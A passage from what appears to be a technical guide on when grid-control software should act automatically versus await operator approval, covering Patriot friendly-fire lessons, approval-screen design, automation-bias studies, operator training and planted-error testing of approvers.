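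According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile, so this looks more like a hurried approval than a missed veto. The second shooting, of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, is closer to a veto. Hawley reports that after the Tornado was lost, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before it fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired. The only veto left was to abort the missile in flight.

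The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary of the US Central Command's inquiry. Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992 and is not a neutral witness, but the British inquiry supports his criticism of the training.

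If Hawley is right about the launchers, a grid operator could make the same mistake. Suppose she blocks the tie switch on feeder A while a crew is working, and the software still has a restoration plan waiting. When she removes the block, she may think she is only making the switch available, but the software carries out the plan. Blocking a switch should therefore cancel any plan that uses it, so that the software has to announce a new one.

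The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. US units shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one error per 20,000 flights but 18% of those units' 11 engagements. Similarly, grid software that checks for emergencies every few seconds can have a tiny error rate per check even though a large share of its proposals are wrong. The share of wrong proposals is what matters when choosing between approval and automatic action.

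After the second shooting, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley writes that this was often too slow against ballistic missiles and in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles arrived, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

### Advance approval

On a transmission grid, advance approval can be a protection scheme that engineers design for a specified event, such as the loss of a particular line. Operators may then arm the scheme (switch it on) only when the grid needs it.

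In the earlier example, two 500-megawatt lines carry 600 megawatts between them. An operator can arm a scheme that disconnects 100 megawatts of generation at the sending end as soon as either line fails, so that the surviving line carries 500 megawatts, within its limit. She can spend several minutes checking the scheme before arming it, even though it may later have to act far faster than she could.

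The scheme fails if the operator forgets to arm it or the grid changes afterwards. If the flow rises to 680 megawatts and the scheme still disconnects only 100, the surviving line must carry 580, or 116% of its limit. A false signal can also make the scheme disconnect generation unnecessarily. An unwanted trip is obvious immediately, but a scheme that is unarmed or set to disconnect too little shows no fault until a line fails. Software can reduce this risk by comparing the armed amount with the present flow and warning the operator when that amount is no longer enough.

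The same problem can affect the advance approval for feeder A, which allows feeder B to supply section 3 if feeder B is already carrying less than 300 amperes. The rule works while section 3 draws 90 amperes. If new customers raise that to 120 and feeder B is carrying 290, the total will be 410. A safer rule would limit the total load and expire after a set period, so that engineers have to review it.

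Advance approval does not rule out complacency, since an operator who arms the same schemes every morning may stop checking them. It does give her and the engineers time to test a rule against many simulated disturbances, which nobody can do within seconds. But their mistakes can be more serious, because a bad rule will cause the same wrong action every time its conditions are met. A rule can also act in a situation they never considered, as automatic load shedding did in Spain when it raised the voltage further.

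### Automatic action within fixed limits

RTE, the French transmission operator, uses automatic controllers in parts of its 63- and 90-kilovolt network. Each manages about ten substations and corrects problems within seconds, according to *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025). Protection relays work below the controllers, in milliseconds. A slower layer above the controllers plans from days to minutes ahead and sets their targets.

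*Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes an earlier design that divides the work between a local controller and a scheduler above it. The local controller sends orders to a battery and to power plants every five seconds, but it has no forecast and cannot act preventively. The scheduler checks the N-1 rule and can discharge the battery in advance to make room for surplus power. In slides on the battery project, RTE (2018) gives a response time of about a second for the local controllers and about five minutes between central set-points. After an incident, the system has to bring the flow back within its limit in the time allowed.

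Operators have an interface to the controllers in the control room, but nobody could approve an order every five seconds. Operators instead have to use their judgement to set the targets and decide when to take over.

The controllers also depend on communications and on the equipment in their zone. The 12-megawatt, 24-megawatt-hour battery size in the earlier design fills after two hours of charging at full power. The controllers can also curtail, or reduce, the output of wind and solar plants. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026) describes this as a way to connect more renewable energy while building less new grid. Measurements and curtailment orders travel over the existing telecontrol network, so a communications failure can leave a controller with old data or prevent its orders from arriving. *Use of co-simulation for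 zonal congestion management systems* (2026) describes a simulator built to test the system under such failures.

A controller that curtails wind farms more than necessary may go unnoticed because the lines look safe, whereas one that fails to relieve an overload soon triggers an alarm. Dekker and Woods describe supervisors in newly automated steel plants in the 1970s who could see little of what the automation was doing. The supervisors often let problems grow because they did not know how their own actions would interfere with the automation. A grid operator should therefore be able to see what the controller has done, why, and how much capacity it has left.

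A switch is either open or closed and can't be adjusted in small steps like batteries or curtailment, so fixed limits for automatic switching need to include how often it can happen. For example, a utility might let software connect a reactor only if two substations measure high voltage for five seconds, and allow no more than two connections in ten minutes before an operator has to take over. The right figures depend on the local grid, but limiting repetition matters on every grid because it stops one faulty measurement from causing a long series of wrong actions.

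### Acting first and approving the lasting change later

A utility can also automate a quick, reversible action and ask for approval of the lasting one. Suppose a line that can carry 50 megawatts is carrying 60 after a failure and will overheat in nine minutes. An empty battery at the sending end automatically starts to absorb 12 megawatts, which lowers the flow to 48. The operator now has up to two hours, instead of nine minutes, to check a plan for rearranging the substations.

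On feeder A, the software could automatically open S1 and S2 and close the breaker to restore section 1, but wait for approval before closing the tie switch. Customers on section 1 would get their supply back sooner, and the operator would still decide whether to connect feeder B. But if the software has misjudged where the fault is, even closing the breaker can re-energise the fault.

For this choice, an action counts as reversible only if someone can undo it before it does harm. An operator can reopen a tie switch in seconds, but if the switch has connected a healthy feeder to a fault, that feeder's customers have already lost power. A power plant may disconnect in a fraction of a second and take hours to reconnect.

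The arrangement can also fail if the quick action leads a busy operator to put off the lasting decision. The overload alarm clears once the battery has lowered the flow, but the overload returns when the battery is full. The screen should therefore keep the approval request open and show how long the temporary remedy will last.

### How utilities have moved between modes

NSTAR, the Massachusetts utility in the 2014 study of restoration technology, used three modes in turn. In the first, operators worked out and controlled the switching themselves. In the second, software worked out the sequence by simulation, but an operator had to validate it before any switch moved. In the third, the software carried out the sequence without validation. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that NSTAR tested all 166 of its automatic restoration loops with operator validation and then made them fully automatic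 in 2013.

The Department does not say how many wrong sequences the operators caught or what error rate NSTAR required before the change. If each loop had produced one correct plan and no wrong ones, NSTAR could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1.8% of plans were wrong. That would not be enough for feeder A, where checking stops being worthwhile only when the error rate falls to 0.8%, and for which 376 correct plans were suggested earlier. NSTAR also found places where its radio network could not reach the equipment, which checking the switching plans alone would not reveal.

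In 2014, CenterPoint still required validation but planned to try full automation on a limited number of substations and feeders before extending it. Such a trial limits how many customers an unexpected error can affect.

DTE, a utility in Michigan, is taking smaller steps in the trial mentioned earlier, which compares the software's results with real faults. In 2023, DTE began a five-year programme to install restoration software on all its 3,300 feeders. By February 2026, according to DISTRIBUTECH, the software was locating faults automatically and recommending how to isolate them, but not yet how to restore supply. DTE traces each unacceptable result to its cause, such as an error in the network model, a bad measurement or a fault in the software.

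DTE counts a fault location as accurate if it is within 800 feet (about 240 metres) of the real fault or in the same protection zone. That is close enough to help a repair crew but may not be close enough for safe switching. On feeder A, a fault 100 metres beyond S2 is in section 3. If the software places it just before S2, the location passes the distance test, but closing the tie switch would connect feeder B to the fault. DTE therefore has good reason to judge separately whether each plan isolates the smallest possible section.

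Georgia Power, also in the 2014 study, used a simulator that removed the need for field trials, whereas DTE stresses the value of real data. A utility needs both simulation and real data before it stops requiring operator approval. Real faults reveal errors in the network model and the sensors, while a simulator can reproduce storms and rare combinations of failures that might take years to occur.

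### Where a person's authority should lie

The main reason to have a person authorise every consequential action is that unforeseen events occur. Limits set beforehand cover only the conditions foreseen when they were set. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argue that people are still needed to deal with unforeseen events, to act as the last defence when automation fails, and to judge actions with very serious consequences. An operator may also know something that the software does not, such as what a field crew has just reported by telephone. Even a pause for approval can help, as it probably would have in the case of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operators needed more control over its major actions.

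The opposing view is that approval within seconds is human control in name only. Hawley writes that military developers have claimed to meet a requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The Tornado's fate depended heavily on decisions made long before the crew saw it on their screen. The British inquiry's list of contributory factors included very broad criteria for recognising a missile, the rules for firing in self-defence and training that taught the crew to trust the system. If the decisive choices come earlier, a utility should apply its most careful human judgement then, when engineers have time to test and debate the limits.

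But people who decide in advance can be careless too. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot system misclassified aircraft and missiles. Neither the software upgrades nor the training fully dealt with the problem. Approving actions in advance therefore helps only if someone has the duty to revise the limits when tests or incidents show they are wrong.

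The choice should depend on what the operator can add in the time available. Her approval is worth relying on if she can make a check that might reveal an error, finish it before the deadline, and take another action if she rejects the plan. If any of these conditions is missing, limits set beforehand should determine what the software may do. This applies to most actions that allow less than half a minute for a decision, and to some slower ones where the operator has no information beyond what the software already uses.

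### Choosing a mode

The table gives a starting point for each type of action. An error rate is "low" if it is below the point where approval stops being worth its delay, and "high" if it is above. That point was between 2.4% and 3.8% for a five-minute approval on feeder A. The time boundaries are a judgement, and a utility should replace them with the approval times it measures in its own control room.

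| Time left for a person | Can someone undo the action before it does harm? | Error rate | Suggested mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | Yes | Low | Automatic action within fixed limits |
| Under 30 seconds | Yes | High | Automatic action only in small steps, and only if an independent measurement agrees |
| Under 30 seconds | No | Low | Advance approval for stated events |
| Under 30 seconds | No | High | No automatic action; keep a larger safety margin before the event |
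| 30 seconds to 5 minutes | Yes | Low | Veto window, or automatic action if customers are waiting |
| 30 seconds to 5 minutes | Yes | High | Approval if tests show that operators can check in time, otherwise small automatic steps |
| 30 seconds to 5 minutes | No | Low | Quick reversible action first, then approval; advance approval if no such action exists |
| 30 seconds to 5 minutes | No | High | Quick reversible action first, then approval; a larger safety margin if no such action exists |
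| Over 5 minutes | Yes | Low | Automatic action with a report to the operator, or a veto window if waiting is cheap |
| Over 5 minutes | Yes | High | Approval |
| Over 5 minutes | No | Low | Approval if a wrong action could spread beyond the local grid, otherwise a veto window |
| Over 5 minutes | No | High | Approval with an independent calculation |

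## Designing the prompt, the workload and the training

A utility that keeps the approval step can improve the screen, cut the operator's other work or change her training. A new screen element usually takes up seconds during the event, while training takes hours beforehand. The times below for feeder A are estimates that a designer can use to plan a simulator test.

### Measurements that could prove the plan wrong

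The most useful reading on an approval screen is one that would look different if the plan were wrong. Suppose the software places the fault in section 2 of feeder A. Indicators at S1 and S2 record whether the short-circuit current passed through them. The current passes only S1 if the fault is in section 2, but passes both if it is in section 3, so only the indicator at S2 can distinguish the two cases. A screen could list the open breaker, the indicator at S1 and a dozen other readings that agree with the plan, yet omit the S2 reading that the operator needs to check the fault's location.

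Reading the indicator takes perhaps five seconds if it is on the approval screen, and 20 if the operator has to open another display. In the Berlin life-support simulation, six of the 11 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened every reading they needed, so a better layout would address the most common cause of error in that study. It would do less for the four who opened the readings without taking them in, who may be helped more by a comparison such as "430 amperes, limit 400" than by a bare number.

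If the software can make a check itself, it should do so before proposing a plan and withhold any plan that fails. The operator is then left with the checks the software cannot make reliably, such as deciding which of two conflicting sensors to believe.

The screen can also show the predicted state of the grid after the action. This kind of display would have helped the pilots Olson and Sarter studied, who had trouble predicting what the automation would do. On a transmission grid, the prediction should include what would happen if any one further element were lost, because live readings do not show a breach of the N-1 rule. If the calculation finishes before the prompt appears, it does not delay the operator, who needs perhaps ten seconds to read the result.

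There is little direct evidence on how many more errors operators catch with such a display. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) found far less research on designing interfaces to automation than on trust or levels of automation. A prediction will also be wrong if its inputs are wrong. If a frozen sensor reports 280 amperes on feeder B when the true load is 340, the predicted load after adding section 3 is 370, which looks safe. The prediction should therefore draw on a second source, such as the substation meter, and the display should show how old each reading is.

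### Offering more than one plan

Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that a single recommendation is the riskiest kind of advice, although their results are mixed. Each additional plan takes perhaps ten seconds to read, so an operator with two minutes has time to compare two or three short plans.

The alternatives help most if they do not all depend on the same assumption. For example, two ways of supplying section 3 are both wrong if the fault is in section 3. Restoring only section 1 is safe whether the fault is in section 2 or section 3. It also gives the operator an option if she rejects the main plan, which reduces the harm that remains after she catches an error.

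### Explanations and confidence

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct. Participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. They performed no better with explanations than with a simple display of the system's confidence.

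Explanations did help in a later study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), in which people solved mazes with an AI system's help. With explanations, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. The notes in the Ohio State hospital study hardly changed how people responded to a prediction, perhaps because they didn't make checking easy enough.

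A designer can test any explanation by asking whether the operator could check it before the deadline. She can check "The fault current passed S1 but not S2" in seconds by reading two indicators. "This pattern resembles earlier faults in section 2" may be true, but she cannot check it in time, and it may only reassure her.

Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*). People used the advice more accurately when the display revealed more about the automation, but the fuller display did not reduce the loss of accuracy caused by having less time. A utility that shortens an approval deadline should therefore test its display again at the new deadline, even if it worked well at the old one.

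A confidence figure takes a second or two to read and can help the operator decide which proposals to examine closely. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, 80 with 99% confidence and 20 with 90%. If the figures are accurate, she can expect 0.8 wrong proposals in the first group and two in the second. By concentrating on the 20 less certain proposals, she would examine about 71% of the expected errors in a fifth of the proposals.

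The software's confidence figures are often inaccurate in new conditions. Software tuned on quiet days may still display 99% in a storm that has damaged half its sensors. It may also give a high figure to a plan based on a frozen reading, because its calculation doesn't detect that the reading has stopped updating. Unlike a percentage, a warning such as "load reading 40 minutes old" shows the operator what to check.

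### Asking for the operator's judgement first

If the operator sees the software's answer first, she may look only for reasons to agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of preventing this in an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. In one, participants decided before they saw the AI system's suggestion; in another, they had to wait for it; in the third, they saw it only if they requested it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but they did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective designs least.

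Answering first can also make people stick to their own answer, which is probably one reason participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* rejected correct advice. An operator who has already chosen the wrong section of feeder A may reject a correct plan for the same reason. When her answer differs from the plan, the software should show the reading that would settle which is right.

Before seeing the software's plan, an operator could mark the faulty section of feeder A on a diagram, with the indicators in view. This might take 20 seconds, whereas planning the whole restoration would take minutes. Marking the section checks the assumption about the fault's location, on which the rest of the plan depends.

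The question in the prompt should require a judgement. If the operator has to type in the load on feeder B, she can copy the number without noticing what it means. Making her wait before she can approve has a similar weakness, because she can spend the wait on the telephone.

### How many prompts an operator can check

A careful check is possible only if the previous prompt has left time for it. Suppose each prompt takes 90 seconds of an operator's attention and prompts arrive at random. If she has no other work, the average wait before she can start on a new prompt is

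wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where s is the 90 seconds and ρ is the share of her time that the prompts take up.

| Prompts per hour | Share of her time | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 135 seconds |

If the operator has two minutes to approve an action, she must start reviewing it within 30 seconds. At 20 prompts an hour, the average wait is already longer than that, even though she is idle half the time. Telephone calls and alarms lengthen it further. The utility should set its limit on prompts for the busiest hour rather than for the whole shift, because 20 prompts that would be harmless over 12 hours are too many in one hour of a storm.

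Having a second person answer the telephones removes some of the operator's competing work without changing the screen. The utility can also reduce the number of prompts by letting low-risk actions proceed automatically within fixed limits. This leaves the operator with fewer but harder cases, so she will need longer for each.

Asking people to check everything can also make them less willing to check at all. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as learning the system's weaknesses and looking for errors there, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded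 people's experiences, and grading lacks a control room's alarms and deadlines, so the result is better evidence about motivation than about detection rates.

At the other extreme, an operator with too little to do may lose track of the grid. The FAA's *Ch3 Automation*, part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Clicking "approve" a few times a night does little to meet that requirement. Planning the next day's switching, or investigating why the software's last plan was wrong, keeps an operator familiar with the network, and she can put either task down when a prompt arrives.

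### Night shifts

In an experiment in Berlin, tired participants approved less and checked more. The researchers gave 32 engineering students the life-support simulation in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave every student a diagnosis, and for half of them it also carried out the repair once they approved. It gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was the night session for half the students and the day session for the other half.

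| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Share of necessary readings checked when the aid was right | 92% | 97% |
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The tired students apparently knew they were at risk of making mistakes and compensated by checking more, which added about three seconds per fault. But they rated the work as more demanding and responded more slowly to the icon that served as a second task. When the aid was switched off at the end of the night session, those whose aid had carried out the repairs had particular difficulty working by hand again.

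In the daytime results, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked about 76% of the necessary readings overall, compared with 95% among the nine who caught it. The seven also checked less as the session went on. This gives some support to the idea that uneventful approvals gradually reduce checking, at least in some people.

The result is not a good reason to worry less about night work. Only 16 people experienced the failure at night, and the simulation produced a fault about every seven minutes, which would help anyone stay awake. A control-room operator on her fourth night shift in a row may go hours without a prompt. The researchers suggest that participants may have checked more to stay alert when they had little else to do. For an approval step, the slower response to the second task is more worrying, because a tired operator may check carefully once she has noticed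 the prompt but take longer to notice it. A louder or more distinctive alert at night takes no time away from checking.

### Training with software that fails

Telling operators that the software can be wrong is much less effective than letting them see it go wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared the two approaches with 23 engineering students. All were told that the diagnostic aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed.

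In the test that followed, the aid again failed to raise an alarm. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. After experiencing this one failure, the first group did almost as well as the second when the aid missed another fault later in the test, with 22% missing it compared with 18%.

The training taught students to distrust the aid when it raised no alarm, but it did not help them catch wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. (This is the study with the 25% detection rate reported earlier.) Both groups had checked only about 60% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis.

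A companion study by the same group trained people with wrong diagnoses instead. These people checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning but, as Bahner and colleagues note, they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. About a fifth of the participants in that study still followed a wrong diagnosis. The clearest evidence that training makes the error less common comes from the 88 students described earlier, who later made far fewer errors if they had seen the aid fail once. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that the two groups in that experiment did not differ significantly in how long they took to decide. Seeing the failure therefore reduced errors without adding measurable time during the event, which none of the changes to the screen can do.

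A warning that the automation can fail does not give operators any experience of failure, so each correct plan they see afterwards weakens its effect. Experiencing a failure has a longer-lasting effect. Reichenbach and colleagues found that after one failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and people were still checking more carefully at the end of the session. Experiencing failures reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

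For feeder A, the training should include wrong recommendations of every kind that the utility expects the operator to catch:

- The software places the fault in section 2, but the indicator at S2 shows that it is in section 3.
- It uses an old reading for the load on feeder B.
- It proposes energising a line where a crew is working.
- It adds an unexpected step on another feeder.
- It relieves an overload but leaves the grid unable to survive the next failure.

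Bahner found that experience with missing alarms does not carry over to wrong diagnoses. It is not known whether an operator who has met a wrong fault location will check the load more carefully, so it is safer for her to practise with errors in both. She should learn right after each exercise which reading would have revealed the error.

Participants in these experiments had to remember the lesson for no longer than a session, but an operator may have to remember it for a year. Until a utility has measured how quickly the effect fades, repeating the exercise before each storm season is a reasonable guess. Too many failures could also teach operators to reject good plans, so the instructor should present more right plans than wrong ones and count both the wrong plans operators approve and the right ones they reject.

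### Practising without the software

Bainbridge warned that an operator who has stopped planning switching herself may no longer recognise a strange plan. Such an operator will also struggle if the software fails. The students who had difficulty returning to manual work at night had used the aid for only two hours.

The *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to judge control rooms, suggest that operators can lower the level of automation when work is light and do tasks by hand to stay proficient. O'Hara and Higgins's 2020 review found that changing the level of automation during work tended to improve performance and people's understanding of the automation. Fewer studies looked at failures, but they suggested that such changes also helped people recognise and recover from them.

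Planned maintenance is a better time to practise than a real outage, because no customers are waiting for power and the operator can take ten minutes. She works out the switching first, then compares it with the software's plan and finds the reason for any difference. This gives her practice in both planning and judging the software. Operators still need a simulator to practise for storms and cascading failures, since planned work never requires a quick decision.

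### Requirements borrowed from nuclear control rooms

The nuclear guidelines give the most detailed design criteria for an approval step, an arrangement they call operation by consent. In one example, a reactor's start-up software stops after each sequence so that the operator can verify the result before authorising the next. The table turns the criteria most relevant to a grid prompt into requirements for feeder A.

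| What the guidelines call for | Requirement for feeder A |
|---|---|
| The automation's inputs and the quality of the data | Show the source and age of the load reading for feeder B |
| The information needed to authorise the next step | Put the indicator at S2, the predicted load and the crew list on the approval screen |
| The valid options at each stopping point and what each implies | Offer "restore section 1 only" beside the full plan, with the number of customers each would reconnect |
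| The status of completed and remaining tasks | Confirm that S1 and S2 are open before asking for approval to close the tie switch |
| The automation's reliability in the present situation | Change a green mark to yellow when a storm has cut off some of the sensors |
| An alert when a problem is beyond the software's capabilities | Make no proposal if there may be two faults and the software can locate only one |
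| Explanations on request, with adjustable detail | Give a one-line reason, with the calculation behind a button |
| As few questions to the user as possible | Ask the operator only for the section where she thinks the fault is |

In the last row, the guidelines and the experiments conflict on whether to ask the operator for a judgement first. Asking one narrow question is a compromise, and a utility should keep it only if it raises the detection rate in a simulator. The guidelines also say that messages from the automation should not interrupt other work unless necessary. A prompt that expires in two minutes has to interrupt, but one about tomorrow's switching can wait in a list.

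NRC's criteria are not binding, and its reviewers can accept a design that departs from them. The newest edition of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) lists updates to several other parts but none to the section on automation. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that much of the research behind that section used students performing simple tasks on desktop computers. The criteria are therefore best used to find what a screen lacks. Meeting them does not show that operators will catch errors with the screen, and they set no time limit for reading it.

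### Redesigning a screen for a two-minute decision

Suppose a pumping station on section 3 of feeder A has backup power for another 150 seconds. Switching takes 30 seconds, which leaves two minutes for approval. As on the hot evening in the earlier example, feeder B carries 340 amperes and has a limit of 400. The software's reading of that load is frozen at 280, so it proposes to supply section 3, which draws 90 amperes, from feeder B.

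The old screen reads "Fault in section 2. Restore section 3 from feeder B? All checks passed. Confidence 96%." The table lists a replacement for each item.

| Item | Old screen | New screen | Time to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Same sound as every alarm | A distinctive sound and a two-minute countdown | 10 s |
| Fault location | "Fault in section 2" | The indicators at S1 and S2; the operator marks the faulty section before the plan appears | 20 s |
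| Switching steps | "Restore section 3" | Every switch in order, including any on other feeders | 15 s |
| Load on feeder B | "All checks passed" | 370 amperes after switching by the software's reading, 430 by the substation meter; limit 400 | 10 s |
| Confidence | 96% | A yellow mark: "One load reading is 40 minutes old" | 5 s |
| Crews | On a separate display | Crews on both feeders and the time of the last update | 10 s |
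| Other plans | None | Restore section 1 only, or also move 60 amperes from feeder B to feeder C | 15 s |
| Answer | One click to approve, a written reason to reject | One click for any choice; reasons can wait until after the event | 5 s |
| Total | | | 90 s |

The operator marks section 2, sees that the two load readings disagree and chooses the plan that uses feeder C. Feeder B will then carry 370 amperes if the substation meter is right, or 310 if the software's reading is right. Once the software can compare the two readings, it should recommend this plan first, because the plan is safe in both cases. The software should also confirm that feeder C can carry the extra load.

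The schedule leaves 30 seconds to spare, too little time to telephone a crew. The utility therefore has to require crews to record their position before they start work, and the software should not offer to energise a section whose record is missing. If the operator does not answer before the countdown ends, the tie switch stays open and the pumps stop, so the pumping station needs its own plan for that case.

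If operators in a simulator take longer than two minutes, the designer should first remove the alternative they choose least often, then shorten the list of switching steps by grouping the routine ones. The designer should keep the indicator at S2 and the two load readings, because without them the operator cannot tell that this plan is wrong.

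## Testing whether approvers really check, and what the rules require

The redesigned screen shows the operator both load readings, but she may still click on the first plan without comparing them. The share of plans that operators approve is one of the least useful figures for measuring how often this happens, though an auditor will probably start with it because it is the easiest to find in the log.

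### Why the approval rate is a poor measure

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether an operator checks plans. If 2% of plans are wrong, a perfect checker approves 98% and someone who never checks approves 100%. But an operator who rejects one plan in 50 at random also approves 98%, including nearly all the wrong ones. Even the gap between 98% and 100% can disappear in a short record. There is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that 50 plans in a row contain no error, in which case a perfect checker approves them all.

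The approval rate is informative only when the software is often wrong and the utility knows it. If independent tests show an error rate of 10%, an operator who has approved 200 plans in a row has almost certainly missed some errors.

A utility could instead recheck every plan afterwards and count how many wrong ones the operators rejected, but naturally occurring errors are too rare for this to measure the detection rate in a reasonable time. If 2% of plans were wrong, 300 plans would contain about six errors. If operators rejected four of them, the estimated detection rate would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 96%.

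### Signs of checking in the log

Tan argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) that a record of approval is not evidence that the approved plan was right. A rule requiring someone to review everything does not by itself record what the reviewer checked. For each prompt, the log should therefore keep the plan, the readings on screen at that moment, the displays the operator opened and the time she took.

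The time an operator takes to approve is useful only when compared with the least time anyone needs to read the evidence. A tester can measure that minimum by asking several experienced operators to read the indicator at S2, both load readings and the crew list as fast as they can, and then questioning them about what they saw. Suppose the fastest needs 15 seconds. If 60 of 200 live approvals took less than that, then in at least 30% of cases the operator cannot have read all the evidence after the prompt appeared. Before concluding that nobody checked, the tester should see whether the operator had opened the same displays shortly before the prompt.

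| Measure | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Very little, unless the software is often wrong | Whether anyone checked |
| Share of approvals faster than the minimum reading time | Operators did not read the evidence after the prompt | Whether they spent longer times on the plan or on the telephone |
| Share of approvals with every necessary display open | Operators skipped evidence | Whether they took in what they saw |
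| Recall of a key reading just after answering | Operators looked without seeing | Whether they would act on a reading that contradicts the plan |
| Share of planted errors rejected | Wrong plans get through | Whether operators check as well on a live shift |

These measures lose their value if managers turn them into targets. An operator who knows the minimum is 15 seconds can wait 16 and open every display out of habit.

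### Running a planted-error test

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that a tester deliberately shows to an operator in a simulator. The best source of planted errors is the record of the software's mistakes, such as bad measurements and errors in the network model found during trials. The test should also include every kind of error used in training.

Before the test, two or three experienced operators should examine each planted plan without a deadline, agree that it is wrong and point to the reading that reveals the error. Otherwise, a "miss" may only be a reasonable difference of opinion. If the experienced operators cannot find the error, an approver will not find it in two minutes either, and the utility needs another safeguard against it.

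The simulator has to reproduce the sensors' faults as well as the grid. If the planted error depends on a frozen load reading, the reading must stay frozen on every display that uses that sensor, or operators will find a clue they would not have in reality. Phone calls, alarms, deadlines and staffing levels should match those of a busy shift.

The utility should agree with operators in advance that simulator sessions will sometimes contain wrong recommendations, but it should not tell them which session or which plan. An announced test of the approval step will measure how well people check when they expect an error.

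Most recommendations in a session have to be correct, and a few of the correct ones should look unusual, so that operators cannot succeed by rejecting anything unfamiliar. One planted error among 25 correct plans is workable. This is about twice the 2% error rate in the example above, but each test session needs at least one error.

### How many planted errors a test needs

If 30 operators each see one planted error and 24 reject it, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. The lower limit is the true rate at which 24 or more rejections would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 24 or fewer would be equally rare.

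| Planted errors caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Whether 30 is enough depends on what share of wrong plans operators have to catch. With a five-minute approval on feeder A, they have to catch 38% if the software errs 5% of the time. The whole interval lies above 38%, so 30 is enough. If the software errs 3% of the time, they have to catch 65%, which is inside the interval, so the utility would need a larger test.

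Operators who catch 30 errors out of 30 could still be missing one error in ten, according to Lijo's rule, used earlier for runs of correct plans (three divided by 30). Such results also hold only for the configuration tested, so a new screen or a major software update calls for a new test.

Thirty answers from ten operators give less information than 30 answers from 30 operators, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between them. With three answers each and a correlation of 0.3, the 30 answers count as about 19, and the interval widens to roughly 54% to 94%.

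The total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 30 planted errors consist of six each of five kinds. Operators would still score 24 out of 30 if they caught every wrong fault location, old load reading, endangered crew and unexpected switching step but missed every plan that breaks the N-1 rule. A tester should report each kind separately, even though six trials give only a rough estimate for each. Catching six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

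### Separating judgement from a leaning towards yes

Operators may approve wrong plans because they cannot tell them from right ones, or because they can tell but are reluctant to reject any plan. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, distinguishes between these two causes.

In the theory, every plan gives the operator an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong plans look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. She rejects a plan when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her ability to judge, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, and her leaning, called c, is the position of the threshold. With H as the share of wrong plans rejected and F as the share of right plans rejected,

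d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

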